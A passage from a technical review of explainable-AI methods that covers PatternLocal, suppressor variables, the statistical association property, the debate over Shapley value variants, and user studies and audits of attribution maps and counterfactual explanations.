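Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on the linear, XOR and moving-shape tasks from XAI-TRIS. With a network of dense layers, it clearly beat the other attribution methods on the XOR and moving-shape tasks, although edge detectors matched or beat it when the shapes moved over smooth noise. In another XOR test, they gradually replaced independent noise with smooth noise. Every other method got worse, while PatternLocal stayed stable.

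That stability is good evidence that PatternLocal handles suppressors. Some of its advantage must have another source, because according to the paper's visual assessment, the improvement was most marked with independent noise, which contains no suppressors. Averaging over many training images probably also removes random errors from the surrogate's weights. The comparison leaves out PatternNet and PatternAttribution, so it doesn't show how much PatternLocal improves on the earlier pattern methods.

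In the second benchmark, a convolutional network classified brain scans by the shape of their artificial lesions. PatternLocal and LIME scored patches of similar pixels, while the other methods scored single pixels. The table's distance error is how far the score would have to move to cover the lesions, as a fraction of the greatest possible distance.

| Method | Distance error, all scores | Score outside lesions, all scores | Distance error, scores above 0.9 | Score outside lesions, scores above 0.9 |
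|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 97% | 0.102 | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97% | 0.196 | 98% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 89% | 0.166 | 54% |
| DeepLIFT | 0.103 | 90% | 0.171 | 57% |
| Edge detector (Laplace) | 0.131 | 96% | 0.185 | 100% |

When all scores were counted, PatternLocal did much worse than integrated gradients and hardly better than LIME. Gjølbye and colleagues suspect this is because patches spread moderate scores over large areas, and the error measures penalize these scores heavily although people would ignore them. They consider it more realistic to count only scores above 0.9, with the highest score scaled to 1. With this cutoff, PatternLocal had the lowest distance error and selected 2.5 patches per scan, compared with 4.5 for LIME.

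The explanation is plausible, and someone reading a scan would probably look at the strongest patches first. But the table reports only one cut-off. Even there, integrated gradients put a larger share of its score on the lesions, though its results varied widely from scan to scan. The paper's conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks does not fit these figures.

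PatternLocal would also be hard to tune on real data. The width of its kernel largely determines whether it removes a suppressor. The researchers chose the kernel's width and shape by checking which values brought the maps closest to the known correct pixels on a separate set of images, but a hospital with real scans would have no correct maps to check against. They tuned the other methods in the same way, though most of those had few settings or none. PatternLocal also needs training images that line up with one another, as brain scans do and ordinary photographs don't.

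## Suppressor variables: a case where the methods disagree

Pattern methods try to keep suppressor variables out of explanations. Researchers disagree about whether the methods should, because the model does use these variables. The dispute is easiest to follow in a problem small enough to work out every explanation by hand.

### One classifier, three answers

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, study a problem with two features ("XAI" is short for explainable AI). The class $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and

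$$x_1 = y + \eta_1, \qquad x_2 = \eta_2$$

Both $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are normally distributed noise with an average of zero. Take variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8. Only $x_1$ carries the class, so a classifier that saw only $x_2$ could do no better than guess. But $x_2$ does help to estimate the noise in $x_1$. The best estimate is

$$0.8 \times \sqrt{0.8/0.5}\; x_2 \approx 1.012\,x_2$$

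The best classifier subtracts this estimate from $x_1$, giving $f(x) = x_1 - 1.012\,x_2$, and chooses class 1 when the result is positive. The subtraction reduces the noise variance from 0.8 to 0.29 and raises accuracy from 87% to 97%.

Now explain the decision for the input (1, 0), where $f = 1$. The gradient is the weight vector, (1, −1.012), so it ranks the uninformative feature slightly above the informative one. The nearest counterfactual by Euclidean distance follows from the formula for linear models:

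$$x' = (1, 0) - \frac{1}{1 + 1.012^2}\,(1, -1.012) \approx (0.51,\ 0.50)$$

The pattern comes from the covariance of each feature with the output. The first entry of the features' covariance matrix is 1.8 because the class adds a variance of 1 to the noise in $x_1$:

$$\mathrm{cov}(x, f) = \begin{pmatrix}1.8 & 0.506\\ 0.506 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ -1.012\end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix}1.288\\ 0\end{pmatrix}$$

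The output's variance is also 1.288, so the pattern is (1, 0). The second entry is zero because the classifier subtracts exactly enough of $x_2$ to make the output uncorrelated with $x_2$.

| Explanation | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (the weights) | 1 | −1.012 |
| Change that reaches the nearest counterfactual | −0.49 | +0.50 |
| Pattern | 1 | 0 |

The counterfactual here also depends on the distance measure. With summed absolute change, it is (1, 0.99), which alters only the suppressor. With the scaled distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend, only $x_1$ changes, because it varies more. But scaling does not always leave the suppressor unchanged. Suppose two features each contain the class plus their own noise, and a third feature is the sum of the two noises. The classifier $x_1 + x_2 - x_3$ then recovers the class perfectly. If the noise is strong, the suppressor $x_3$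 varies the most, so the counterfactual changes only $x_3$.

### LIME, integrated gradients and Shapley values

Wilming and colleagues derive the scores that other popular methods give for the same classifier. LIME fits a linear model to the classifier, which is already linear, so its scores are roughly proportional to the classifier's weights for every input. Integrated gradients scores each feature as its weight times the difference between its value and the baseline's, so the suppressor scores zero only when the two values are equal. (The paper's formula for integrated gradients has squared terms, which a linear model can't produce.)

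Shapley values depend on how the method fills in absent features. The marginal version draws their values from the data without regard to the features that are present, while the conditional version draws values that are typical given those features. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version but approximated it with the marginal one, which is much easier to compute.

| Method | Scores at (1, 0) | Scores at (1, 0.5) |
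|---|---|---|
| LIME, up to scale | (1, −1.01) | (1, −1.01) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −0.51) |
| Shapley values, marginal | (1, 0) | (1, −0.51) |
| Shapley values, conditional | (0.95, 0.05) | (0.70, −0.20) |
| Pattern | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

At (1, 0), integrated gradients and marginal Shapley values appear to agree with the pattern only because 0 is both the baseline and the average of $x_2$. Conditional Shapley values give the suppressor a small score even at this point. Given only $x_1 = 1$, the expected output is 0.90, because a reading that high probably includes a little upward noise. Learning that $x_2 = 0$ then raises the expected output to 1. Learning $x_2$ first leaves the expected output unchanged, so the Shapley value of $x_2$ is the average of 0.10 and 0, or 0.05.

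The usual tests of attribution would not count the suppressor's score as an error. If we shuffle the values of $x_2$ among the inputs, accuracy drops from 97% to 81%, so a test that corrupts features and measures performance would show that $x_2$ matters. Wilming and colleagues prove that two such tests, pixel flipping and permutation importance, both assign importance to the suppressor.

### The statistical association property

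In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe and colleagues propose a condition that rules these scores out. An attribution method has the statistical association property if a significant non-zero score for a feature always means that the feature, taken by itself, has a statistical association with the target, which is the class or quantity the model is meant to predict:

$$\text{feature } j \text{ gets a non-zero score} \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \text{ and } y \text{ are statistically dependent}$$

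The implication runs one way. A method may give zero to a feature that is associated with the target, and a useless method that gives zero to everything has the property. The authors accordingly call it necessary but not sufficient. Their argument has two premises:

1. People use explanations to check models and data, to make discoveries and to choose what to intervene on. All these uses take a high score as a sign that the feature is associated with the target, so they need the property.
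2. Popular methods lack the property. The list includes gradients, LRP, LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations.

It follows that these methods do not reliably serve those purposes.

The two-feature problem establishes the second premise, since one counterexample is enough to show that a method lacks the property. How much this matters in practice depends on how common suppressors are. Age could be a suppressor if a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, while blood pressure rises with age, because a good model would then correct for age. *Feature salience* suggests that a watermark overlapping the object in a photograph could also be a suppressor, because a model would need to recognise the watermark to discount it. But Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, admit that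 the effect on real explanations is hard to estimate.

Their own evidence comes from 8-by-8-pixel images. The class affected pixels in the two left corners, and a distractor affected pixels in the two upper corners, so the upper right corner contained no information about the class. The researchers trained linear classifiers on 100 such datasets and measured how well each method's scores separated the informative pixels from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6, while PatternNet and PatternAttribution came close to 1. The pattern methods had an advantage because the benchmark treated the signal's pattern as the correct answer. In one example, their maps for a single image also looked like their average map and barely resembled the image. Still, some methods would mislead anyone searching for the signal, because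 they gave the uninformative upper right corner more credit than the lower left one, where the signal was free of the distractor.

### Which purposes need the property

The first premise is harder to assess, because the three purposes need different things.

The strongest support for this view comes from scientific discovery. *cc-Shapley*, which Haufe co-wrote, describes a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. Both carbohydrates and diabetes raise the reading. In this example, a reading of 120 implies a 93% chance of diabetes if the patient's carbohydrate intake was 10, but less than 1% if it was 60. For the same reading, a good model therefore lowers its estimate as the breakfast gets larger, and Shapley values give a large breakfast a negative score. A researcher who took the score as a finding about diabetes would wrongly conclude that a big breakfast protects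 against it.

Yet the property also rules out some real discoveries. Suppose a disease occurs when exactly one of two genetic variants is present (XOR), and each variant independently occurs in half the population. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* that in this kind of data neither feature is associated with the target, but together they predict it perfectly. A method with the property must give both variants a score of zero. This is awkward for Haufe and colleagues, whose own example of a discovery is a disease that depends on a complex interaction of unknown genetic factors. The method in "cc-Shapley" does take interactions into account. It credits the suppressor's contribution to the feature that the suppressor corrects, so breakfast scores zero and the glucose reading's score takes breakfast into account.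 This requires a diagram of what causes what.

For interventions, the property is too weak if the goal is to change the class itself, and unnecessary if the goal is to change the model's output. In the two-feature problem, $x_1$ is associated with the class only because the class influences $x_1$, so altering $x_1$ would not change the class. Raising $x_2$ from 0 to 1 does reverse the model's decision, and an applicant who only wants the loan might be satisfied with that.

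That leaves checking models, where the property faces its most serious objection.

### True to the model or true to the data

The objection is that the classifier's output depends on $x_2$, and its accuracy would drop by ten percentage points without it. An explanation that assigns zero to $x_2$ therefore seems wrong about the classifier.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, provide the principle behind this objection. They distinguish real features from the numbers fed into the algorithm. To explain the algorithm, they argue, we should ask what happens when we set some of the numbers and leave the others unchanged. The causes of the real features don't matter here, since the algorithm responds only to the numbers. They use this argument to defend marginal Shapley values over conditional ones. They object to crediting features the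 model ignores and do not discuss suppressors, but by their standard a suppressor deserves a score.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) named the debate in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* and took a more conciliatory position. Marginal Shapley values are true to the model because they obey the Dummy axiom, which requires a score of zero for any feature that never affects the output. Conditional Shapley values are true to the data because they spread credit among correlated features. Chen and colleagues think the right choice depends on the application, but that being true to the model is best for most uses of explainable AI.

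The researchers support this with two experiments. In the first, a logistic regression predicted which borrowers would default. For each borrower, they ranked the features by Shapley value, replaced up to ten of them with their averages in that order, and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. Marginal values did much better. This result was almost guaranteed, because a feature's marginal Shapley value in a linear model is exactly the change in output from replacing it with its average.

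The second experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model was a lasso, a linear model that sets many weights to zero and tends to keep only a few of any group of correlated genes. Ranking the genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal ones. Switching to an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes, also increased the number that marginal values recovered. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional values took six hours. The choice of model may therefore matter as much to a scientist as the choice of explanation.

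This debate divides the methods differently from the dispute about suppressors. Conditional Shapley values, the version that is supposed to be true to the data, also give the suppressor a nonzero score. They satisfy neither the Dummy axiom nor the statistical association property.

### The reply, and two kinds of change

Wilming and colleagues accept that knowing which inputs influence a model can be useful, for instance when debugging it. They reply that nobody can understand a model apart from its data. Correlated features do not vary independently, so changing one alone tests the model on inputs it would rarely or never receive.

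An example from Ewald and colleagues illustrates the reply, though they use it for a different purpose. A model outputs $x_1 - x_2$, and in the data the two features are always equal and unrelated to the target. The output is zero on every real input, so neither feature has made a difference to a prediction. But shuffling $x_1$ raises the model's average squared error from 1 to 3, so the feature counts as important under permutation importance.

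Much of the disagreement is about what "changing a feature" means. Wilming and colleagues describe a disease marker whose normal level differs between the sexes, although the disease is equally common in both. If women's readings run 2 units higher and the model subtracts 2 for women, a man with a reading of 5 and a woman with a reading of 7 get the same output. If the man had been born a woman, his reading would have been 7 and the output would have stayed the same. But if a clerk enters the wrong sex on his form, the output shifts by 2. The model uses the recorded sex to make its diagnoses independent of the patient's actual sex.

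Someone who checks this model for discrimination needs to know both facts. An attribution method would show that sex matters, but a developer who responded by deleting sex from the model would introduce a bias, since healthy women would start to look ill. A pattern would show that the output doesn't vary with sex, but not that a clerical error in recording a patient's sex can change the diagnosis.

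The pattern also does not show a weakness of the classifier in the two-feature problem. If the noise in $x_2$ stopped tracking the noise in $x_1$, perhaps because the hospital replaced one of its scanners, accuracy would fall to 81%, below the 87% that $x_1$ achieves alone. An engineer who had seen only the pattern would have no reason to monitor $x_2$.

The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who requires every explanation to satisfy the statistical association property. Haufe and colleagues do not require this. They write that no single explanation can answer the questions of a regulator worried about protected attributes, a physician worried about irrelevant features and a developer who wants to remove unused ones. Their argument is more convincing as the narrower claim that a score showing that a model uses a feature does not show what the model uses it for.

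### The reverse case

A pattern can also mislead in the opposite direction, by giving a nonzero score to a feature that the model ignores. This happened with a poor model in the heartbeat example, but it can also happen with the best possible model. Let $x_1$ be the signal and $x_2$ the signal plus independent noise. The best model ignores $x_2$, so its weights are (1, 0) and its output is $x_1$. Each feature's covariance with the output equals the output's variance, so the pattern is (1, 1).

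Changing $x_2$ has no effect on the output. Gradients, integrated gradients and marginal Shapley values all give it zero, and the nearest counterfactual does not change it. Someone who read the pattern as a guide to changing the decision would put half of their effort into a feature the model does not use. The statistical association property does not prevent this mistake, because $x_2$ is associated with the target.

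Conditional Shapley values make the same kind of attribution. In an example from Janzing and colleagues, two features are always equal, each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model outputs $x_1$. At (1, 1), both features score 0.25. Chen and colleagues found the same effect in a linear model trained on health survey data to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Conditional Shapley values were nonzero for body mass index, which was not an input to the model.

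Chen and colleagues see a use for scoring a feature that the model leaves out. A lender may exclude a sensitive attribute from its model but include other features that act as proxies for it, and a score for the missing attribute would reveal the dependence. They add that simpler tools, such as a table of correlations, can also reveal it.

Wilming and colleagues suggest keeping only the features that both influence the model and are associated with the target. PatternAttribution already does something similar for a linear model, giving (1, 0) in both the suppressor problem and the reverse case. This avoids both mistakes, but the zero for $x_2$ does not show whether the model uses the feature to cancel noise or ignores it.

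### Matching the method to the question

In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) replace the single idea of an irrelevant feature with several exact definitions, each for a different question. The table applies these definitions to $x_2$ in the suppressor problem, $x_2$ in the reverse case and one of the two features in the XOR example.

| Question about the feature | Suppressor | Reverse case | XOR |
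|---|---|---|---|
| Does the output change if only this input changes? | yes | no | yes |
| Does the feature help to predict the target by itself? | no | yes | no |
| Does it help once the other feature is known? | yes | no | yes |
| Would the best possible model do worse without it? | yes | no | yes |
| Would setting it in the real world change how common each class is? | no | no | no |

The answers to all five questions are the same for the suppressor and the XOR feature, even though the suppressor only cancels noise and the XOR feature is half of the rule that determines the target. They can be distinguished because the suppressor is correlated with the feature it corrects, while the two XOR features are independent. No list with one score per feature contains this information.

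The third question is often the practical one. Ewald and colleagues imagine a doctor who wants to know which biomarkers are associated with a disease and which she has to measure for the best prediction. In the suppressor problem, only $x_1$ is associated with the target, but the best prediction requires both features.

Each explanation of the two small models supports one kind of conclusion and invites another that fails:

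| Explanation | What it answers | Inference that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, LIME | How does the output respond near this input if one feature changes alone? | A large score means the feature is related to the class. |
| Integrated gradients, marginal Shapley values | How much of the difference from the baseline does each input account for? | A zero means the model ignores the feature. |
| Conditional Shapley values | How much does learning each value shift the expected output? | A non-zero score means the model uses the feature. |
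| Nearest counterfactual | Which nearby input gets a different decision? | Making the change would alter the class itself. |
| Pattern | How does each feature vary with the output across the data? | Changing the feature would change the output. |

PatternLocal, the method of Gjølbye and colleagues, asks the pattern's question about the data near one input.

The first of these failed inferences is common in published research. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) examines how business researchers use attribution methods and describes how they move, usually without acknowledging it, from how a model's prediction varies with a feature to how the real outcome varies with it. In the diabetes example, a researcher would start with the fact that, at a given glucose reading, the model predicts a lower risk for patients who ate more, and conclude that people who eat more carbohydrates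 for breakfast are less likely to have diabetes. That conclusion is false because breakfast and diabetes are independent in the example.

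## What people learn from each kind of explanation

A correct explanation can still leave its readers with false beliefs about the classifier. Only experiments with people can show how often this happens, and they are rare. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which only 36 of 127 papers on counterfactual explanations included any evaluation with users.

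Many evaluations measure only whether people like an explanation. The more useful ones test whether people can then name the features a classifier relies on, or predict its decisions. The main experiments of this kind date from 2019 to 2022, before diffusion models became the usual way to make counterfactual images, so they tested an earlier generation of methods.

### Finding the features a classifier relies on

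Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, deliberately built biases into a network and then tested people on it. The images showed two invented cartoon animals made of blocks. Peeky's legs point inwards and Stretchy's point outwards. When the leg position is ambiguous, colour helps to tell the animals apart, because Stretchies are more often red and Peekies more often blue. The shape of the blocks also varies with leg position, but it adds no information when the legs are ambiguous. Background and posture are unrelated to the class.

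The researchers then changed one attribute at a time to see what the network had learned. Changing the legs altered 42% of its decisions, colour 7% and block shape 4%. Background and posture altered about 3%, but in no consistent direction, so the researchers counted them as irrelevant.

Each of 240 online participants saw one of three explanations of this network:

- **Plain examples:** 50 images, sorted into five columns by the network's logit.
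- **Counterfactuals:** rows of images in which an animal gradually changes from one class to the other.
- **Concepts:** groups of images with highlighted regions that produce similar activity inside the network.

The counterfactuals needed no separate generator, because every step of this network can run backwards. It turns an image into a list of features, $\varphi(x)$, and computes the logit as $w \cdot \varphi(x) + b$. Shifting the features along $w$ and running the network in reverse gives the counterfactual:

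$$\tilde x = \varphi^{-1}\big(\varphi(x) + \alpha w\big)$$

Its logit differs from the original by exactly $\alpha\lVert w\rVert^2$.

Participants then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The table excludes people who misunderstood the task, leaving 192 participants.

| Attribute | Correct answer | Plain examples | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
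|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | relevant | 86% | 100% | 46% |
| Colour | relevant | 59% | 82% | 32% |
| Block shape | relevant | 93% | 90% | 32% |
| Background | irrelevant | 96% | 79% | 19% |
| Posture | irrelevant | 70% | 71% | 32% |
| All five | | 81% | 85% | 32% |

Overall, counterfactuals did not help people significantly more than plain examples did, but they did help people find the colour bias, which was hard to see in the examples. Many participants expected a relevant feature to separate the classes perfectly, so they dismissed colour as soon as they saw a blue Stretchy. However, the researchers had not planned the comparisons for single attributes in advance.

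Counterfactuals also misled some people about the background, which changed slightly along with the animal. The average change, measured with a second network, was 0.045, compared with 0.44 for the animal's colour. Of the 21 participants who noticed the background change, 12 concluded that the background mattered, even though the change was too small to have much effect on the network being explained.

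The group that saw concepts did worse than chance on every attribute, and 81% of them called the background relevant, while 46% called the legs relevant. Sixt and colleagues had expected trouble, because highlighting an animal's body doesn't show whether its colour, shape or posture matters. An attribution map has the same limitation, but the study didn't test one. The concepts may also have been poor, since their correlations with the logit were only 0.21 to 0.34.

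The researchers excluded nine people from the plain-examples group, 18 from the counterfactual group and 21 from the concept group based on their written answers, which complicates the comparison. If an explanation causes misunderstandings, excluding the people who misunderstood makes the explanation look better than it is.

### Predicting what the classifier will do

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each one, participants could consult 12 similar photographs. The network had classified six of these correctly, missed the animal in three and wrongly detected it in three. Half of the participants also saw LRP maps for these 12 examples. Nobody saw a map for the photograph being judged,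 so participants had to apply what they had learned to a new image.

People predicted 60.7% of the network's outputs correctly with maps and 55.1% without them. The difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one photograph in 14. The maps didn't make people more confident. The network reported an animal in ten of the 14 photographs, so someone who always answered "yes" would have scored 71%. Participants predicted 47% of the network's false detections and only 37% of its misses.

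The maps had a larger effect on what people noticed. Participants also listed the features they thought the network was sensitive to. With maps, 84% of the listed features were ones a map can highlight, such as ears or legs, compared with 55% without maps. People who saw maps mentioned colour and background less often. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that maps may distract people from properties like contrast and lighting, which can influence a network but don't belong to any particular pixels.

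*GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) found much larger differences between methods. Its classifier labelled chest X-rays as pneumonia or healthy, and 118 people, nearly all without medical experience, tried to predict the classifier's answer for 12 images, half of which it had misdiagnosed. Each person could move a slider from the original X-ray to one of three explanations: a counterfactual X-ray, a LIME map or an LRP map. The table gives the counterfactual group's advantage in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

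| Outcome | Compared with LRP | Compared with LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the classifier's answer | 1.47 | 1.55 |
| Describing what it pays attention to | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Trust in the classifier | 0.58 | not significant |

The first row probably overstates what people understood. Unlike Alqaraawi and colleagues, the researchers showed an explanation of the same image whose output people had to predict, and a counterfactual reveals that output. If the lungs become clearer as the slider moves, the classifier must have predicted "pneumonia". Participants learned the right answer after each image, so they could pick up this rule without knowing how the classifier worked. The generator changed the classifier's decision for 95% of test images, so the rule nearly always worked. The LIME and LRP maps gave no such clue, because they showed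 only positive scores and the lungs matter for both answers.

The second row is better evidence, since participants had to describe the classifier in their own words. They earned points for mentioning cloudy or clear lungs, the main difference between the two classes in the training data. But the researchers did not check that the classifier used this difference. Some people in the LRP group wrote that it looked at the spine, abdomen or armpits. They earned no points for this, although X-ray classifiers sometimes do rely on such regions. The reliability of the LRP maps is also doubtful, because they used the positive-only rule in the convolutional layers, and this rule makes maps nearly independent of a network's later layers. The study had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show whether LIME or LRP helped at all.

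For images, the best prediction scores came from a display that showed people many altered versions of the same picture. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divided photographs into 49 patches and searched for minimal groups of patches that kept at least 90% of the network's confidence when the rest were blacked out. They call these groups sufficient, but the groups are closer to pertinent positives because the search tests only one background. For 80% of the images, ten patches or fewer were enough. Many images had several such groups with little or no overlap, which a single heatmap does not show.

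Their display, a structured attention graph, starts from up to three of these groups and shows how the confidence falls as patches are removed one by one. To test it, the researchers showed people two partly covered versions of a photograph and asked which one the network would classify more confidently. Guessing would get 5 out of ten questions right on average. People with the graph averaged 8.6, compared with 5.3 for those with Grad-CAM and 5.4 for those with I-GOS, an attribution method that builds on integrated gradients.

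The test questions suited the graph, which lists the network's confidence for combinations of patches much like those in the test. Scores fell significantly when another group saw only the sufficient patches. People apparently couldn't infer from the patches that are enough for a class what would happen when some of them were missing.

Evidence on tabular data is mixed. Delaney and colleagues describe two experiments with simulated apps. Counterfactuals helped people predict the output of an app that advises on drink-driving, but didn't help them predict the advice of an insulin app. In the insulin experiment, people followed the app's advice even when it was wrong.

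### Satisfaction without understanding

Ratings of satisfaction and trust are much easier to collect than evidence of understanding, but they aren't a good substitute for it. In pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues, participants called a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

In the X-ray study, Mertes and colleagues report that people with LIME maps trusted the classifier about as much as people with counterfactuals did, although they understood it much less well. The trust result is uncertain because the published statistics are inconsistent. The test statistic (t = −0.29) would imply almost no difference in trust, but the p-value (0.07) suggests a moderate one.

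*Alterfactual Explanations* (Mertes, Karle and colleagues, 2022), a later experiment by some of the same researchers, separates the two more clearly. It uses an invented AI that judges whether historical documents are forged. The AI always uses the word count, sometimes uses the colour of the parchment and never uses the year. An alterfactual explanation changes irrelevant features as much as possible without changing the decision. For a forged document with 40 words on dark parchment from 150 BC, the alterfactual has 40 words on light parchment from AD 200. The counterfactual has 51 words and is otherwise unchanged. The counterfactual shows that, with everything else fixed, the low word count was necessary for the decision, and the alterfactual suggests that it was also sufficient.

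People who saw alterfactuals were significantly better at judging which features mattered than people who saw counterfactuals, both kinds of explanation, or no explanation. Most of their advantage came from judging the parchment colour, the feature that matters only sometimes. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the three groups that saw explanations, so satisfaction ratings would not have identified the explanation people learned most from.

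This experiment was small, however. It had 113 participants, but the researchers moved everyone who never opened an explanation into the group without one. Judging from the published statistics, only about 45 people remained in the other three groups, so a real difference in satisfaction could easily have gone undetected. Moving people also meant that the groups were no longer random, and those who open explanations may be more careful in general. The experiment's classifier, with three features and three rules, was far simpler than a neural network.

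### Counterfactuals as teaching material

An explanation might also teach people the classifier's task. Goyal and colleagues tested this with their counterfactual method, which replaces parts of one bird photograph with parts of another. In each session, a participant used nine training photographs to learn to tell two species apart, then classified five new photographs from memory. After a wrong answer in training, one group saw the regions that distinguish the two species according to the counterfactual, another saw a Grad-CAM map, and a third was told only that the answer was wrong.

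The 26 participants, all graduate students in machine learning, averaged 78.8% with counterfactuals, 74.3% with Grad-CAM and 71.1% without an explanation. The evidence for these differences is weak. The researchers report 87% confidence that counterfactuals beat no explanation and only 51% confidence that they beat Grad-CAM, both below the usual standard of 95%. Nine people with no knowledge of machine learning improved more, from 61.7% to 72.4%. These results concern what people learned about birds, which a student could learn from the highlighted regions without being able to say when the network would make a mistake.

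People asked to produce counterfactuals make very different changes than algorithms do. Delaney and colleagues gave 42 computer science students 50 handwritten digits that a network had misclassified and asked them to edit each one so that the network would label it correctly. The researchers compared these edits with counterfactuals from four algorithms, including CEM and the method of Wachter and colleagues.

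The students made larger changes than three of the four algorithms, and their digits looked more like typical examples of the correct class. The network's average confidence in that class was 0.94 for the students' digits and between 0.33 and 0.66 for the algorithms'. The half of the students who were told to make the smallest possible changes changed less than the others, but still more than those three algorithms. In a pilot with five people and simple drawings, the network misclassified a helicopter as a mushroom. Participants corrected it by adding rotor blades, while the algorithms changed a few pixels.

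In Delaney and colleagues' experiment, nobody chose between explanations or learned from one, so it doesn't establish their conclusion that people prefer counterfactuals close to a typical member of the class. The students also couldn't see where the network's boundary lay, so a large, unmistakable change was the safest way to get the right label. The comparison used the average of all the students' edits to each digit, which may look more typical than any single edit. The results do suggest that people think of a digit's parts rather than its pixels, which fits Browne and Swift's view that the features in a counterfactual need to be meaningful.

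### What audits have exposed

Auditors have more time than participants in an experiment and can check what an explanation suggests. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) used both attribution maps and generated images on the same classifiers. They trained networks as other researchers had trained published COVID-19 detectors, with positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another. The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

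| Method | What it exposed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps | reliance on the letters that mark left and right, arrows, image edges, shoulders and the outline of the heart, as well as the lungs | what it was about each region that mattered |
| Generated images | clouding of the lungs, markers and annotations, brightness at the borders | which of these differences the networks used |
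| Edits by hand | a change in the prediction after swapping the markers or moving the shoulders | features that nobody thought to edit |

The generated images showed what kind of change in the lungs turned a negative X-ray into a positive one, which the maps could not show. A map that highlights the lungs could mean that the network uses signs of disease there or that it uses the exposure of the film. The generator made the lungs cloudier, which is also what a radiologist would look for.

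But the generator learned the differences between the two collections of X-rays without using the classifiers, so its images show what a classifier could use. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the new class. DeGrave and colleagues take this as evidence that the generator had changed most of the features the classifiers relied on, but it shows only that the combined changes were enough to change the prediction. The manual edits are therefore the most important step. Swapping the left and right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray shifted the predictions significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size.

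DeGrave and other researchers later audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless skin lesions. According to the trade publication HealthITAnalytics, they paired each classifier with its own generative model, which produced versions of a lesion that looked "more benign" or "more malignant" to that classifier. Two dermatologists then evaluated the images and described the changes in words.

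Reassuringly, the classifiers used signs that dermatologists also use, such as irregular dark pigment and a bluish-white veil over the lesion, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). But the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024), a University of Washington article about the audit, reports that hair and the pinkness of the surrounding skin also influenced at least one classifier. One classifier responded to darker images and cooler colours. A heatmap could not easily have shown this, for the same reason that LIME can't show that a sepia tone made a photograph "retro".

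Attribution maps remain common in later audits. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024) used Grad-CAM and gradient maps on X-rays that a network had correctly classified as positive. Both highlighted relevant parts of the lungs. The finer gradient maps also marked tubes, heart-monitor wires and annotations, which the paper treats as possible shortcuts. Editing out a highlighted wire and running the network again would test whether the network relies on it.

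Generated medical images have since become much more realistic. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (2025), eye specialists could hardly tell counterfactual retinal images made with a diffusion model from real ones. This realism makes the images easier to use in an audit or in teaching, but the test did not measure whether the specialists understood the classifier better.

### Pattern-based explanations

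None of these experiments and audits tested a pattern-based explanation on people. Kindermans, Clark, Gjølbye and their colleagues evaluated pattern methods by computation, so their results don't show whether a scientist who sees a pattern draws the right conclusion from it.

The heartbeat example would make a simple experiment. One group would see the filter, (1, −1), and another the pattern, (1, 0). Both groups would be asked which sensor picks up the brain signal and which sensor's failure would spoil the output. The pattern should help with the first question but could easily mislead people on the second, because the output depends on both sensors.
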